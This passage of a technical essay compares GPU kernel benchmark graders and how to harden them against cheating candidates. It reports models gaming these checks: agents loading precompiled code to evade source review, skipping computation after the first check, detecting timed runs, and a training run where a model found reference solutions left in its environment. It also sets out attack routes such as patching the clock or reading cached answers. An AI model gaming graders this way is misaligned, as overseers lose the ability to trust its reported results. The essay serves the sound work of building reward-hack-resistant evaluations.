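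The drawback is lower sensitivity. Their speedups varied by about 1% between runs, so they count a kernel as fast enough if both speedups are at least 0.98 relative to the human-written version. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of the response time. Making it twice as fast speeds up the response by about 1%, which is no more than the variation between runs. Making it twice as slow still passes, because the speedup is 1/1.02, or 0.9804.

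This is probably the best published method for deciding whether a kernel is safe to use in a real system, and it catches faults that isolated tests miss. On average, models wrote kernels that passed all the unit tests in 43% of cases, but the kernels also met the accuracy and speed requirements in only 19% of cases. The method would be a poor way to rank fast kernels or to reward small improvements in training.

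### Sending the GPU calls to another process

PyGPUBench's developers assume that the same process runs the candidate's Python code and launches its kernels. *KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits these jobs between two processes. On NVIDIA hardware, the candidate runs in a client process that has no GPU context. When it calls the GPU, a substitute driver forwards the call to a second process, which holds the context and passes the call to the real driver.

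After a launch, the client writes the request into memory that both processes share and doesn't wait for a reply, so it can send the next request while the GPU works. This keeps forwarding from adding the full delay of a message to every run. The client waits only for calls that need an answer, including those for timing events. The receiving thread keeps checking for new requests for a short time before going to sleep, because waking it would take several microseconds.

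Feng and colleagues built KREX to let many AI agents share GPUs, and tested it on more than 20,000 recorded benchmarking commands. For kernels longer than 10 milliseconds, 95% of the measured times were at most 0.30% above those from an ordinary run. This limit rose to 1.58% for kernels longer than 1 millisecond and 3.90% for those longer than 0.1 milliseconds. These errors include the effects of both GPU sharing and forwarding. Forwarding distorted the timings more on AMD hardware, so they switched it off there.

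The evidence is weakest for the shortest kernels, which are the ones that make the objection serious. For kernels under 0.1 milliseconds, even a second ordinary run on NVIDIA's H20 GPU gave times up to 12.1% higher at the 95th percentile, so Feng and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the error came from their system. They also tested forwarding by itself and found no slowdown in the median, but the kernel in that test ran for about 30 milliseconds.

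KREX assumes cooperative candidates and doesn't defend against cheating. The script that times a kernel and checks its output runs in the client alongside the candidate. A grader could adapt the idea by moving that script out of the client and having the second process record its own events. The candidate's Python and C++ code would then have no clock to patch. Its GPU code would still run in the second process's context, so the expected output would have to be in a third process.

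### PyGPUBench's compromise

PyGPUBench leaves the clock, the checking code and the candidate in one process, and tries to make that process hard to attack. A test goes roughly like this:

1. The parent process creates a temporary file for the results and starts a child process.
2. The child generates the test data before any timed run. Compiled C++ code moves the inputs to GPU memory that it gets directly from CUDA, so PyTorch has no record of where they are.
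3. The child removes the results file's name from the file system before it calls the candidate, so that the candidate can't open the file again.
4. Just before each run, the C++ code copies the inputs back to their usual place, with less than 1% of the values deliberately wrong. It clears the GPU's L2 cache, corrects the wrong values and launches the candidate's kernel.
5. As that kernel finishes, a checking kernel starts immediately and examines blocks of the output in random order.
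6. The C++ code writes the results to the file, and the parent reads them.

The wrong values in step 4 are needed because making the timing realistic creates a security gap. Copying the inputs leaves them in the cache, where the candidate could read them unrealistically fast, so the library then has to clear the cache. This gives any code the candidate has left running a moment to start work before the timer starts, but that code would be using wrong numbers. Correcting the values puts a little of the input back in the cache, which the developers accept.

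Step 5 is meant to catch candidates that return early and finish on another stream. The check starts immediately, which leaves them little time to finish, and it goes through the blocks in random order, so they can't safely leave the last blocks until later. The checking kernel may slightly slow the end of an honest candidate's run, because the two briefly compete for the GPU.

In the GPU MODE discussion about timing each call, one of PyGPUBench's developers explained that the compiled code is meant to reduce overhead as well as make attacks harder.

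Running the candidate in a child process protects the parent, but the child also contains the expected output, the checking code and the clock. The library therefore still depends on its developers' assumption that models are unlikely to write sophisticated low-level exploits.

### Is that still a safe assumption?

*Recent updates for pygpubench* (2026), from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists two releases of the library, 0.0.1 and 0.0.2, both from February 21, 2026. Version 0.0.2 was still the newest release there in June, although the code on GitHub had changed by April. In the newer version of *PyGPUBench*, the test script passes the library the name of the candidate's function, so the script never has to import the candidate itself, which makes it harder for a grader's author to run untrusted code in the parent by mistake. The newer version still has the shared address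 space and the assumption about models.

*Harden checker and warmup behavior* (josusanmartin, March 2026) followed up a security review which found that code in the child process could forge results that the library would accept. Its changes were a stopgap. For a full fix, josusanmartin recommended moving validation across a trusted boundary, so that it doesn't rely on secrets in the worker process. This is essentially the argument for separation, which the library's developers had rejected because of timing.

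Part of the assumption is also out of date, because models can now produce compiled extensions. Some agents in *SOL-ExecBench* loaded precompiled machine code to avoid a review of their source code. Many kernel tasks call for C++ anyway.

Blocking every easy attack in Python can also make a model more likely to exploit the grader's remaining weaknesses. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on a software benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model had been finding the reference solutions in old versions of the code left in the test environment. After the team fixed this, it found several subtler forms of reward hacking.

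In late 2026, the assumption seems reasonable for a contest where people inspect the leading entries, especially with a screening tool such as the one Baslak and colleagues built. It isn't safe to rely on when training a leading model, because a training run may make very many attempts, and if even one works, training reinforces it.

### Protecting a clock inside the worker

*SOL-ExecBench* also times candidates with CUDA events inside the worker, and does much to make the measurements repeatable. It fixes the GPU's clock speed, which otherwise changes with heat and load, and runs one benchmark at a time on each GPU. Each candidate gets 10 untimed warm-up runs and then 50 timed ones. The benchmark does this three times and averages the results. Before each timed run, it clears the cache by writing zeros to a 256 MB block of memory.

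*SOL-ExecBench*'s checks on threads and timing functions help keep the measured times accurate. Its shifting of memory addresses is a weaker protection against caching, because the inputs contain the same numbers in every timed run and submitted code can identify them by their contents. The benchmark relies on a language model's review of the source to catch this. It also bans extra streams, which prevents some hidden work but rules out some legitimate optimisations.

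*CANN Bench*, Huawei's benchmark for its Ascend chips, runs each operator in a new subprocess and takes its times from a profiler, which reports how long each kernel ran on the chip, so communication between processes doesn't affect them. The benchmark first runs a heavy matrix multiplication to bring the chip to its sustained peak, rather than fixing the clock speed. It credits speed only if it can attribute the measured work to the candidate's own kernel. This rule would stop a candidate from copying an answer with ordinary library code, but not from writing a kernel that copies it.

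By default, *CANN Bench* computes the reference output on the CPU with 64-bit numbers, mainly for accuracy. This also means that the reference implementation leaves nothing in the chip's memory for a do-nothing kernel to pick up. But if the calculation runs in the same subprocess as the candidate, the answer is still in main memory. Each operator also has 80 hidden test cases, which help against memorised answers but don't stop the candidate from reading the current one.

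Both benchmarks estimate the shortest time that the hardware could possibly take, and score a correct kernel by how close it gets:

score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

Here T is the candidate's time, B the baseline's time and L the hardware limit. A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Both benchmarks treat a time below the limit as a reason to investigate, but a candidate that controls the clock can report a false time above it. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a false time of 51 would score 0.98.

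The four graders make different trade-offs:

| Grader | Where the candidate runs | Where the clock is | What the candidate might still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyGPUBench | A child process | In compiled code in the same process | The answer, the checking code and the clock |
| SOL-ExecBench | Its own subprocess | In the same process | The answer, which the benchmark sends there, and the clock |
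| CANN Bench | A new subprocess for each operator | In a profiler | The profiler, and the answer if the same process computes it |
| RealisticTritonBench | Inside an AI framework | In a client outside the framework | The answers to unit tests, but not the clock |

### Separate runs for correctness and speed

A grader can combine these designs by checking correctness in one worker and speed in another. The first worker sends its output to the checker, which holds the reference implementation. This communication can be slow because it isn't timed. The second worker runs the kernel and times it with CUDA events and a compiled loop. The checker computes the expected outputs for the timed inputs only after the second worker has ended. A candidate could still tamper with the timing in the second worker, but neither worker would have the expected outputs in its memory.

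Many graders already do part of this. *KernelZero* (2026), a system that trains a model to write kernels, runs each candidate in its own process, checks the output, does two warm-up runs, times three more with CUDA events, and then ends the process. Using two workers means starting two processes, and in a typical command that Feng and colleagues measured, start-up and compilation already took 81% of the time, against 8.5% for the timed loop. A grader can compile the candidate once for both workers, but each worker still needs its own GPU context, which takes hundreds of milliseconds to create. The extra start-up time slows the grading but doesn't affect the measured speed.

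The checker should not use a GPU while another candidate is being timed on it. When Feng and colleagues ran eight commands on one GPU without protection, the measured times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long. Contention can also change which kernel appears faster. In one case, one kernel took 49.0 microseconds and another took 50.3 when run alone, but with 64 agents competing for the hardware, the first measured 53.9 and the second 49.3.

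The greater risk with separate runs is that the candidate could compute the output properly when the grader checks it, but return junk when the grader times it. Some agents in *SOL-ExecBench* similarly skipped the arithmetic after the first successful check. Code can also recognise a timed run from its surroundings, as some patches in SWE-fficiency did by looking for a timing function on the call stack.

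The grader therefore has to check outputs from the timed runs too. It can keep those outputs and send a random selection to the checker after the clock has stopped. If the candidate skipped the work in half of its runs, checking 10 outputs would miss this about once in 1,000 times. If it skipped the work in one run in ten, 10 checks would miss it 35% of the time, and 44 checks would reduce that to 1%. The worker must hand over all the outputs before it has access to the grader's selection, or the candidate could compute only the selected ones.

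*CANN Bench* has a second trial, off by default, that repeats the correctness check with new inputs and changes every floating-point input by 0.01 in case the candidate has predicted the random numbers. The contributor who measured how much time it takes to wait after every call in the GPU MODE contest suggested running slow checks only in separate "integrity repeats", so that they don't distort the scores. This works only if the candidate can't tell an integrity repeat from a timed one. The candidate can't notice a check that happens after the run has ended.

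None of this proves that the reported time is right, but the coordinator can check it against its own clock. Suppose the worker reports 5 microseconds for each of 10,000 runs, but the coordinator waits 500 milliseconds for the batch instead of about 50. The extra 45 microseconds per run may have a harmless cause, such as clearing the cache, so the coordinator should first run a trusted kernel through the same loop to measure the normal overhead. This comparison can expose a patched timer or work hidden on another stream without timing any single run from outside, but it is too coarse to catch a candidate that understates its time by a few percent.
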